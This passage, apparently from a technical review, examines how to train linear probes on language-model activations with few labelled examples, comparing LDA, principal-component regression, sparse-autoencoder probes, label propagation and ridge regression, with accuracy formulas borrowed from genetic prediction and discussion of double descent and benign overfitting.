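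LDA can do better when the covariance is estimated from other data. Ten thousand unlabelled transcripts would give a much better estimate than 100 labelled ones, but they contain both classes, so their covariance includes the gap between the class averages. This is harmless if the researcher knows the true mean difference, but if her estimate is noisy, LDA shrinks the real part of it relative to most of the noise. The factor is 1 + π(1 − π)D², where π is the proportion of positives and D is the separation of the classes in standard deviations along the best direction. With D = 3, this is 3.25 when half the transcripts are positive and 1.09 when 1 per cent are. For a common behaviour, it is therefore safer to estimate the covariance from known negatives, provided the positives vary in the same way.

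### How much the correction helps

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured directions across the whole range between the mean difference and an almost unshrunk LDA. They tested three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews. The best directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 and lay near γ = 1/2, or somewhat closer to the mean difference. The mean difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. It was worst in Gemma, where most of its length apparently lay along directions unrelated to the concept.

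The ranking changed when they added the directions to the model's activations to change its behaviour. For truthfulness, γ = 1/2 had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Even Gemma's mean difference, which hardly separated the classes, made true answers more likely relative to false ones. Changing a behaviour may therefore require a different direction from detecting it.

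Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report similar results in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. Across three models and three data sets of factual and hallucinated answers, the average AUC was 0.834 for the mean difference, 0.920 for LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 0.952 for a logistic probe with a well-chosen ridge penalty. The Ledoit–Wolf formula minimises error in the covariance, which need not give the best probe. When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, a logistic probe's AUC fell to 0.499. They took this as evidence that the signal is mainly a shift in the mean, but the drop would occur whatever the labels are, because the best logistic probe has coefficients of exactly zero once the two classes have equal averages on every feature in the training data.

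Their data sets contained 4,135 to 20,000 examples, so the results are weak evidence about performance with 100 labels. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tested smaller samples, mostly with ten or fewer labelled texts per class, on four tasks with 4 to 150 classes. On 4,096-dimensional embeddings from the model E5-Mistral, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beat a tuned linear probe and a nearest-average classifier in all 16 settings. Its advantage shrank as labels were added. On embeddings from two other models, methods that adjust for the covariance did not generally win. After further tests, Qu attributed the difference to the model, not to the number of dimensions.

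Qu also found that skipping shrinkage can make results unreliable. Some software for a related family of methods handled the missing inverse by discarding directions with no within-class variation. With equal numbers of examples per class, those directions contained all the differences between the classes. One method then had only rounding error to work with, and its accuracy varied by up to 57 percentage points depending on the number of processor threads.

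All three studies estimated the covariance from labelled examples, so none tested whether thousands of unlabelled transcripts would improve a probe with 100 labels, even though this potential improvement is the strongest theoretical argument for LDA.

### Regression on principal components

Principal-component regression reduces the number of coefficients before it uses any labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the unlabelled activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The researcher keeps, say, the first ten components, replaces each transcript's 4,096 features with its positions along them, and fits an ordinary probe. She then has to estimate only 10 coefficients and an intercept from her 100 labels. Ridge shrinks a direction's contribution gradually as its variance falls, while principal-component regression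 keeps the top components in full and drops the rest.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses PCA to reduce activations to 128 components, then uses LDA to distinguish eight kinds of reasoning step. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* describes a probe that needs labels only to set its intercept, because it takes its direction from the first principal component of differences between random pairs of examples.

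The method fails when the behaviour depends on a low-variance direction. In the example with two correlated features, the negative transcripts have a variance of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). A probe that keeps only the first component has an AUC of about 0.64, which is lower than the mean difference's AUC. More labels don't reduce its error, because the discarded component contains most of the useful information.

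Similarly, the mean-difference direction accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variance in the hallucination data. On one of the data sets, Lee and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.795 with five principal components and 0.925 with 100. Partial least squares, which uses the labels to choose its components, reached 0.926 with five. Its first component is the mean difference, and later ones add directions that help predict what the earlier ones don't explain. With three components, it outperformed a logistic probe trained on all features when there were 200 labels or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more.

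Giving low-variance directions equal weight can also make a probe worse. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance, the logistic probe's AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. The rescaling enlarges directions that contain mostly noise, and a ridge penalty no longer suppresses them. Labels are needed to tell whether the behaviour depends on a low-variance direction, since unlabelled data can only show that its variance is low.

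### A few positives and many negatives

Researchers studying rare behaviours have very few positive examples and almost unlimited negative ones. In work presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available.

One task was to recognise spam in a collection of Enron emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The spam task had 1,750 negatives and the dishonesty task had 340. The experiments compared 13 probe designs and repeated the training with 10 random splits of the data. The test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives.

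As well as AUC, they measured recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, which is the share of positives a probe catches when it flags 1 per cent of negatives. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC. The text-message rows test the spam probes on SMS messages, which their training data did not include.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
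|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A calculation for the mean difference gives a similar pattern on the original tasks. The error variance of each coordinate is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so if the classes start out equal, adding negatives can at most halve it. In the earlier example with 100 independent directions and 5 positives, going from 5 to 1,750 negatives raises the AUC from about 0.82 to 0.88. With 100 positives, going from 100 to 1,750 negatives raises it only from about 0.973 to 0.978, because the direction is already accurate.

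The extra negatives may also make a probe more specific to its training data. With all the negatives, the probes had a slightly higher AUC on text messages when there were few positives, but they caught fewer spam messages at the strict threshold. That loss matters more than the small gain in AUC for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

In a further test on Qwen3 models, probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples, though some smaller models did better than larger ones.

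This is limited evidence about rare misbehaviour because it comes from only two tasks, and spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly, so the results don't cover emails it has trouble classifying. They probed one layer per model and fixed the settings in advance for the main results. They did not test the standard difference-of-means probe or LDA, although one of their designs compares a transcript with the two class averages.

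### Synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write more spam based on 1 to 10 real examples. It wrote at most five emails at a time, and a program rejected duplicates. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the number of positives worked best.

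Results got worse at 10 and 20 times the original number, especially with very few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails, and they found several very similar emails when they read some of them. Performance fell most for the probes that compare each email with the class averages. If generated emails differ from real ones in style, the average of the positives moves by half that difference when half the positives are synthetic, and by 95 per cent of it at 20 times. More synthetic examples reduce the random error but increase this bias.

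Language models can also imitate spam easily, because they were trained on a lot of it. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have to check that the synthetic transcripts contain it, which requires the human reading she was trying to avoid.

### Label propagation

Label propagation extends a few labels to many unlabelled examples. The classic version, described in *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024), links similar examples and passes labels along the links. It relies on neighbours usually sharing a label, which can fail for transcripts because the nearest neighbours may share a topic but differ in the behaviour being labelled.

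*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reduces this risk by using the labelled responses to find an LDA direction. It then projects every response onto that direction and assigns each unlabelled response to the class whose labelled members lie at the most typical distances from that response.

A simpler version trains a probe and treats its predictions as labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* trains a probe on up to 500 pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one, uses it to label as many as 50,000 more pairs, and trains a language model on the result. With the smallest model, the probe's labels were correct for 58, 62 and 75 per cent of pairs in three data sets. Human annotators agreed with each other on only about 63 per cent of pairs in the first of these, so 58 per cent is less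 bad than it looks. Models trained on the probe's 50,000 labels consistently did better than models trained directly on the 500 human labels.

That success doesn't extend to estimating effects. If a researcher scores 50,000 transcripts with her probe and then regresses those scores on the same features, she gets her original coefficients back with standard errors of zero. The regression treats the probe's scores as 50,000 new observations, but the coefficients still contain all the error from the first 100 labels.

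## Whether a behaviour depends on few features or many

Feature selection suits a behaviour that depends on a few features, and ridge regression suits one that depends on many. The number of features that matter depends on both the behaviour and how the researcher describes the model's internal state.

### One direction in two bases

Suppose a model has two activation coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a behaviour score equals x₁ + x₂. Both coordinates affect the score. A researcher could instead describe each activation by u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. The score is then √2 × u, so only one feature affects it. If the score equals x₁ alone, one effect in the original coordinates becomes two in the rotated ones.

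A basis is a set of axes for describing activations. The behaviour x₁ + x₂ has two effects of 1 in the original basis, and a single effect of √2 if the axes are rotated so that one points along x₁ + x₂. Ridge regression makes the same predictions in both bases, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squared effects, which is 2 here. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute effects, so its penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.4λ, and its predictions depend on the basis.

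An SAE changes the basis on a larger scale, from activation coordinates to units. If a probe has effects w on the coordinates, the effect of unit i is roughly w·dᵢ, the overlap between w and the unit's direction dᵢ. If w points along one unit's direction, thousands of small effects on coordinates become one large effect and some small overlaps. But if the behaviour depends on only one of 4,096 coordinates, the overlap with a typical direction of length 1 is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so one effect becomes 16,384 small ones, one for each unit.

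Even a small change of basis can alter how many features a probe seems to need. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, estimated which directions in the activations of Gemma-2-2B most influence the model's output, and removed the rest. On 36 classification tasks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, probes limited to between 1 and 32 coordinates were more accurate after the removal. Removing directions can only discard information, so the probes improved because the remaining information was easier to read from a few coordinates.

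The number of features needed also depends on the behaviour. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, single neurons identified some properties of text well, while distinguishing true factual statements from false ones took about 1,024 neurons. In a different basis, a few features might have been enough for the second task too, and supporters of SAEs hope that SAE units provide such a basis for many behaviours.

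### Sparse probes on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested their expectation that a probe on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) units would need fewer labels and be less able to fit incorrect ones.

The study used 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used activations at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used a lasso penalty and took as inputs the 16 or 128 SAE units whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million units.

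Most comparisons simulated a researcher who tries several probes on a data set, keeps the one with the highest validation AUC, and measures its AUC on separate test data. The ordinary probes were logistic regression with a ridge penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The selection was run twice for each data set, first with only these probes and then with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures what a researcher gains from having SAE probes available.

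| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Picked for 14 of 113 data sets; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce labels | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 proportions of positives from 5 to 95 per cent | No average gain at any proportion |
| Label noise | 11 proportions of flipped labels from 0 to 50 per cent | Worse on average than logistic regression |
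| Changed test data | Eight data sets with translated or altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression when testing label noise and changed test data, because validation scores would have been misleading in those cases.

At the smallest training sizes, many probes had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so a failure to select them can't explain the lack of gain. A weakness of the design is that adding several SAE probes creates more chances to pick one that did well on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also lost on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods directly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with Llama-3.1-8B either, although they were clearly better on a few data sets.

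In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported that ordinary linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly when the requests differed from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes, and part of the disagreement comes from which baseline the probes are compared with. With last-token features, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2 per cent of the data sets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each unit's highest activity across all tokens instead, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent on a sample of 60 data sets. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the ordinary probes also draw on all the tokens and learn how to weight them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that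 the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

One data set, CoLA, did show the expected protection against wrong labels. Its sentences are labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them on the sentences where the vote and the label differed. A single SAE unit agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 units, which did considerably better than logistic regression on activations. The three were about equally accurate across all test sentences. A single unit can't adapt much to labels it fits badly, whether those labels are wrong or correct.

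### Why the SAE basis did not help

One possible reason is that SAE units often represent something narrower than the concept in the labels. The best unit for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A probe for a label that covers both languages would need several units, while logistic regression can learn a direction that the two languages share.

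SAEs also make errors in computing their units' activities. Finding the best sparse description of an activation is itself a lasso-type problem, and an SAE approximates the solution in a single step. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), this approximation is worst when features are correlated or form a hierarchy, which is common in real models. If the right unit's activity is wrong, a probe needs other units to correct it, so there are more effects to estimate.

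Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect basis might give only a mild advantage. This is plausible because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and ridge regression already benefits from this.

Researchers can't check directly how well an SAE recovers a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features were active at a time. Some tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies in which a narrow feature could be active only if a broader one was. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 units on 200 million of these activations. They then matched each unit to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the unit's activity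 indicated whether that feature was present.

The best type of SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic probes trained on the activations averaged 0.974. Every target here depends on exactly one true feature, and every true feature is a linear direction. The SAEs' errors therefore can't be due to concepts lacking a direction of their own, a common defence of SAEs when they do badly on real models. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more correlated, F1 fell slightly, probably because single units mixed features that often occurred together.

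The experiment shows that accurately predicting a behaviour with one true cause can take several SAE units, but the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 doesn't measure what would happen with 100 labels. The logistic probes were trained on plentiful labels for the exact feature they predicted, while the SAE units weren't trained on labels and counted as positive whenever they were active at all. The SAEs also had a quarter as many units as there were features, so some mixing of features was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by saying that SAEs for real models probably have too few units as well.

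### Newer SAEs

Better SAEs could change these results, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Noroozi and colleagues introduced an SAE design in October 2026 that applies a learned linear transformation to the activation, then activates the units whose directions best match the result. On the SAEBench tasks, with 4,000 training examples each, it beat the other available SAEs of the same size on both layers of Gemma-2-2B that they tested. On the broader benchmark, the 113 data sets of Kantamneni and colleagues, it was only marginally better. In one comparison of larger SAEs, a design from 2024 did as well on one layer and better on the other. Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs, including theirs, have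 addressed the earlier objections, but their results on the broader benchmark don't support this. They also used that benchmark's standard amount of training data, so they didn't test whether their design helps when labels are scarce.

Reproducing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily make an SAE better for probing. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a change to the SAE that reduces reconstruction error in a small model, Pythia-160m. Across eight tasks, probes on all the units were 93.71 per cent accurate with the modified SAE and 93.69 per cent with the original. Both figures are high, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

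### A favourable result with proteins

The best evidence that SAE features can help with very few labels comes from biology. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) studied ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. They trained probes to predict how well mutated proteins work, for example how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. Because laboratory measurements are expensive, they trained the probes on 8, 24, 96 or 384 measured sequences, using six data sets that cover five proteins.

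Probes on SAE units did best in 58 per cent of all comparisons with probes on the ESM2 embeddings and on the model's output scores. Many of these comparisons tested mutations or positions that were absent from training. In the 24 comparisons where the training and test sequences were drawn at random from the same pool, the figure was 67 per cent, made up of 13 wins and three ties when scores are rounded to two decimal places.

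Probes on SAE units predicted only slightly better than probes on embeddings. With 24 random training sequences, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.42 for SAE units and 0.39 for embeddings. Two thirds of that gap came from green fluorescent protein, where the correlations were 0.38 and 0.26, and a probe on ESM2's output scores reached 0.43. With 384 sequences, the averages were 0.67 for SAE units and 0.66 for embeddings. The results also varied considerably with the choice of training sequences.

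The most important difference from the language-model experiments is that Tsui and colleagues fitted ridge regression to all 4,096 SAE units instead of selecting features. Their result therefore supports the SAE basis but not the idea that only a few units matter. They also trained a separate SAE for each data set, on sequences related to the protein being studied. A general SAE for a language model has to cover every topic in its training text and may have no suitable unit for a particular behaviour. An SAE trained on transcripts similar to the labelled ones would be a closer equivalent to the protein SAEs, and a researcher could train one without labels.

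The comparison was also less demanding, because Tsui and colleagues averaged both SAE activities and embeddings over all positions in the protein and did not test a probe that learns how much weight to give each position. In the language-model experiments, adding such a probe to the comparison eliminated more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

Tsui and colleagues attribute the advantage to sparsity. They report that the largest 5 per cent of the SAE probe's weights account for about 38 per cent of the variance, compared with 28 per cent for the embeddings. If this means the share of the summed squared weights, the normal distribution that ridge assumes would also give 28 per cent, so the SAE weights are only somewhat more concentrated than that, and the other 95 per cent still account for most of the total. The concentration may also be a poor guide to the true effects, because ridge tends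 to give larger weights to units whose activity varies more.

### What a curve of accuracy against k shows

A common way to judge how many features matter is to rank them, fit a probe on the top k and plot its test accuracy against k. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for values of k from 1 to 512. On nearly all of their data sets, AUC kept rising with k. The rise was fairly smooth on most of them, but on a few AUC jumped at a particular k. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports averages over the same 113 tasks for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. For one of these SAEs, the average AUC was 0.791 with one unit and 0.859 with five.

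Such a curve shows how well a particular procedure predicts with k features, given a basis, a ranking method and a number of labels. It helps someone who wants a probe with few features see how much accuracy they would lose. However, it doesn't measure how many features have true effects, and it can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate that number.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, worked with few labels. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 300 sentences about one person giving something to another, each to be completed with the recipient's name. The model failed on 61. They predicted the failures from the layer 8 activations, using either the top SAE units or the raw coordinates.

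| Features | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Top SAE unit | 0.839 |
| Top 5 | 0.838 |
| Top 10 | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE units | 0.933 |
| 768 raw coordinates | 0.929 |

The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The top unit, whose automatic description refers to cryptographic keys, was active on almost none of those 255. A predictor that only checked for "the keys" would identify 69 per cent of the failures and 99 per cent of the successes, and its AUC would be the average of the two, 0.84. The top unit did no better than this. The next nine units added nothing, probably because they responded to the same word. The curve rose again only when the list included units that helped predict the other failures, so a researcher who stopped at ten units might wrongly conclude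 that one is enough.

The later part of the curve may overstate performance. Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have ranked the units on all 300 sentences before splitting the sentences for cross-validation, which would inflate the results for the top 1 to 100 units but not for all the units or the raw coordinates. Even so, the top 100 units did no better than the raw coordinates.

They also found that the top unit was an unreliable explanation. When they generated new sentences with four other random seeds, a different unit came first each time, although "the keys" always caused many failures. Removing the original top unit's contribution from the activations didn't help, as the model got two of the 45 sentences right instead of three.

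A curve can flatten early even when a thousand features have equal effects. Suppose a behaviour score is the sum of 1,000 units, and half of each unit's variance comes from a shared factor, such as the length of the conversation, while the other half is independent. A single unit then explains about 50 per cent of the variance in the score, and the average of any ten explains about 91 per cent. Judging by the curve, only about ten units would seem to matter, even though all 1,000 have equal effects.

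The opposite error, mistaking a few features for many, occurs when there are too few labels to rank the features correctly. Suppose ten of 16,384 independent units each have a correlation of 0.2 with the score, so that together they explain 40 per cent of its variance. With 100 transcripts, about 750 irrelevant units would have a correlation of at least 0.2 in size by chance. On average, fewer than one of the ten true units would be among the top ten. As the list grew, true units would enter it along with hundreds of irrelevant ones, and the curve would rise slowly, if at all, as it would if the behaviour depended on many features.

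Redrawing the curve with more labels can reveal this second error. With 1,000 transcripts, the ten true units would usually rank in the top ten, and the curve would level off at k = 10. More labels would not correct the first error, because a few of the 1,000 overlapping units can predict most of the score.

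## How accuracy grows with the number of labelled examples

A researcher who can't tell which features matter may still be able to predict the behaviour in new transcripts, because a prediction adds up many weak estimates whose errors partly cancel. Geneticists have a simple formula for how the accuracy of such predictions grows with the number of labels.

### Prediction without reliable single effects

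Suppose a behaviour score has variance 1, and M independent, standardised features explain a share h of that variance. The true score is the part of the behaviour score that these features explain. A researcher estimates the marginal effect of each feature from n transcripts. To predict the score of a new transcript, she multiplies each feature's value by its estimated effect and adds the products.

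Each estimate is the real effect plus an error with a variance of about 1/n. The prediction is therefore the true score, with variance h, plus M small errors, with a total variance of M/n. The squared correlation between the prediction and the true score is

h / (h + M/n) = nh / (nh + M)

Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008) derived this formula for DNA variants in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*. Multiplying it by h gives the share of the variance in the behaviour itself that the probe explains in new transcripts. The table shows this share for h = 0.5.

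| Labelled transcripts | M = 50 | M = 1,200 | M = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

With 1,000 transcripts and 5,000 features, a typical effect is 0.01 and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. Only about 60 per cent of the estimates have the right sign, yet the prediction has a correlation of 0.3 with the true score. The probe captures half the variance of the true score when the number of transcripts is n = M/h, which is 100 for M = 50 features and 10,000 for M = 5,000.

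### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the features are independent, their effects add up, the researcher estimates the effects one at a time, and the new transcripts come from the same population as the labelled ones. It makes no assumption about how the effects are distributed. For 400 people, 20,000 variants and h = 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of 0.100 with the true score. In one simulation of this case by Daetwyler and colleagues, the correlation was 0.097 when all the variants had effects and 0.101 when 95 per cent had none.

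A probe that uses every marginal estimate is therefore no more accurate when only a few features matter. Daetwyler and colleagues give an example with 1,000 relevant variants and 10,000 people. If the explained share is 0.1, the correlation is 0.71 when the researcher knows which variants matter and 0.10 when the researcher doesn't know which of 100,000 variants they are. They suggest that selection methods or Bayesian priors could recover some of the lost accuracy.

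Estimating the effects jointly also helps, because the other features no longer count entirely as noise. For n = 100, M = 50 and h = 0.5, the formula gives 25 per cent of the variance in behaviour, while Frouin and colleagues' approximation for ridge regression gives 33 per cent. The two formulas agree when features far outnumber examples. Frouin and colleagues also show that, in that case, the training error of ridge is about (1 − h)², however many features there are. With h = 0.5 and 5,000 features, a ridge probe would appear to explain 75 per cent of the variance in the 100 training scores but would explain only 0.5 per cent in new ones.

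For yes-or-no labels the same formula applies, but h is the share of variance in the labels themselves. Even if the features completely determine the hidden normal score behind the labels, this share can't exceed 0.64, and it is lower for rare behaviours. Suppose M = n, the features explain half the variance of the hidden score, and 1 per cent of transcripts are positive. The formula then predicts a correlation with the true score of about 0.19 for a random sample and 0.59 for a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In simulations the balanced sample reached about 0.66. *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies* confirms that the formula underestimates accuracy for balanced samples of rare conditions. But to find 50 positives for such a sample, the researcher would have to search about 5,000 transcripts.

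### Estimating the effective number of features

Real features are correlated, so M should be the effective number of features, not the number of columns. Daetwyler and colleagues suggest counting independent stretches of DNA instead of single variants. For activations, a common measure is the participation ratio, which a researcher can compute without labels:

1. Collect many unlabelled transcripts similar to the labelled ones, and standardise the features.
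2. Compute the covariance matrix of the features and its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal components.
3. Divide the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares.

The participation ratio is p if all p eigenvalues are equal and 1 if one component has all the variance. For standardised features, it equals p divided by 1 + (p − 1)c, where c is the average squared correlation between two different features. If c is 0.02, 5,000 features have an effective number of about 50.

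*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* reports a participation ratio of about 1,200 for about 6,700 SAE features with semantic descriptions from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL. If these features explained half the variance of a behaviour score, a probe trained on 100 labels could predict 2 per cent of the score's variance, and capturing half the true score would take 2,400 labels. The effective number also varies between layers, and the study reports 312 for layer 4, 847 for layer 24 and 198 for layer 44.

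With too few transcripts, the estimated participation ratio is too small. If the true value is 5,000, the steps above would give about 98 with 100 transcripts and about 3,300 with 10,000. The substitution assumes that the features all have effects of the same typical size. A probe will be more accurate than the formula predicts if the behaviour depends mainly on high-variance directions, and less accurate if it depends on low-variance ones.

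### When examples and features grow together

Textbook statistics usually fixes the number of features, p, and lets the number of examples, n, grow without limit, so p/n approaches zero. A newer theory lets both grow at a constant ratio, which better describes a probe with dozens of features per example. Gao and colleagues tested one prediction of this theory, that accuracy depends on the ratio n/p.

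In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Dobriban and Wager (2015) apply this approach to ridge regression under the random-effects prior. They were motivated by the fact that ridge often predicts well from highly correlated features, even when there is no reason to expect only a few features to have effects. They cite a comparison on biological data in which ridge did better than the lasso. They call their assumption about the effects very strong. For independent features, their theory improves the genetic formula by replacing M with M(1 − hR), where R is the squared correlation being calculated, because the part of the behaviour that the probe already explains no longer acts as noise. For n = 100, M = 50 and h = 0.5, this gives 29 per cent of the variance, between the two earlier figures.

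For logistic probes, the ratio of features to examples (p/n) also determines whether an unpenalised fit has a finite solution. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, prove that for normally distributed features, the best-fitting coefficients are almost certainly infinite when p/n is above a sharp threshold. With random labels, the threshold is one feature per two examples, which matches Cover's count, and it falls as the true effects get stronger. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider class of feature distributions and to other models for yes-or-no outcomes.

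With 100 transcripts, reducing the activations to 50 principal components may not get the probe below the boundary. Fifty features is exactly the boundary for random labels, and real effects would put the probe above it. Some methods correct the bias of unpenalised logistic estimates when there are many features, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that they don't work above the boundary.

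### The error peak near n = p

A linear probe without a penalty does worst when it has about as many features as training examples. The table shows the expected squared error on new transcripts for probes trained on 100 transcripts. The features are independent and normally distributed, and together they explain half the variance of the score. Always predicting the average score would give an error of 1, and no probe can go below 0.5. With more than 100 features, the unpenalised probe is the minimum-norm fit.

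| Features | Error without a penalty | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 5.5 | 0.79 |
| 110 | 6.1 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

With close to 100 features, essentially only one set of coefficients fits all the scores. The transcripts barely vary along some directions, so the fit needs huge coefficients along those directions to reproduce the noise. With many more features, the minimum-norm fit reproduces the noise through small adjustments to thousands of coefficients. The error therefore falls again, which is the second descent in "double descent".

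Even after the second descent, the minimum-norm fit with 5,000 independent features does no better in this example than predicting the average, because it shrinks almost all of the signal along with the noise. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in test error.

With 100 labels, a probe on 4,096 coordinates is far from the peak, but a probe fitted without a penalty to about 100 principal components of the activations would be at the peak.

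### When a perfect fit is harmless

Some theorists argue that a probe can fit its training labels perfectly, noise included, and still predict almost as well as possible. *Benign overfitting* is their name for this. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for it in terms of the variances along the principal components:

- The total variance divided by the largest variance must be small compared with n, so that a few directions dominate.
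- Beyond the strongest directions, there must be a long tail of weak ones, whose effective number is large compared with n.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) similarly divides the directions into a strong group, much smaller than n, and a weak group with a large effective dimension. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) studies the same effect under weaker assumptions about how the features are distributed.

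An example shows why these conditions help. Suppose activations have 20 strong directions with a variance of 50 each and 4,000 weak directions with a variance of 0.5 each. The behaviour depends only on the strong directions, which explain half of its variance. With 100 transcripts, the weak directions add about 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and little to the other entries. A ridge penalty of λ = 2,000 has the same effect, so the minimum-norm fit shrinks the strong directions' coefficients much as ridge would. The weak directions absorb the noise in the training scores, but each of their coefficients is tiny and hardly affects a new prediction. The error on new transcripts is about 0.62, compared with about 0.60 for a researcher who knew the 20 strong directions and chose the best penalty.

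Activations seem to meet the first condition. *Improving text classification* (Buckmann and Hill, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B's final-layer activations on short texts. In the median task, the first principal component accounted for 23 per cent of the variance, so the total variance was only about four times the first component's. The first ten components accounted for 58 to 79 per cent.

The second condition is more doubtful, because the variances of activations tend to decline gradually instead of splitting into a strong and a weak group. Suppose the variance of the i-th of 4,096 components is proportional to 1/i. With 100 examples, about 18 directions would count as strong under the theory, and the effective number of remaining directions would be about 540. That is only about five times the number of examples, so fitting the noise would reduce accuracy noticeably, though not disastrously.

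Overfitting that is benign for prediction can still mislead a researcher who interprets the coefficients. In the example above, the coefficients of the weak directions are entirely noise.

### Why the best penalty can be negative

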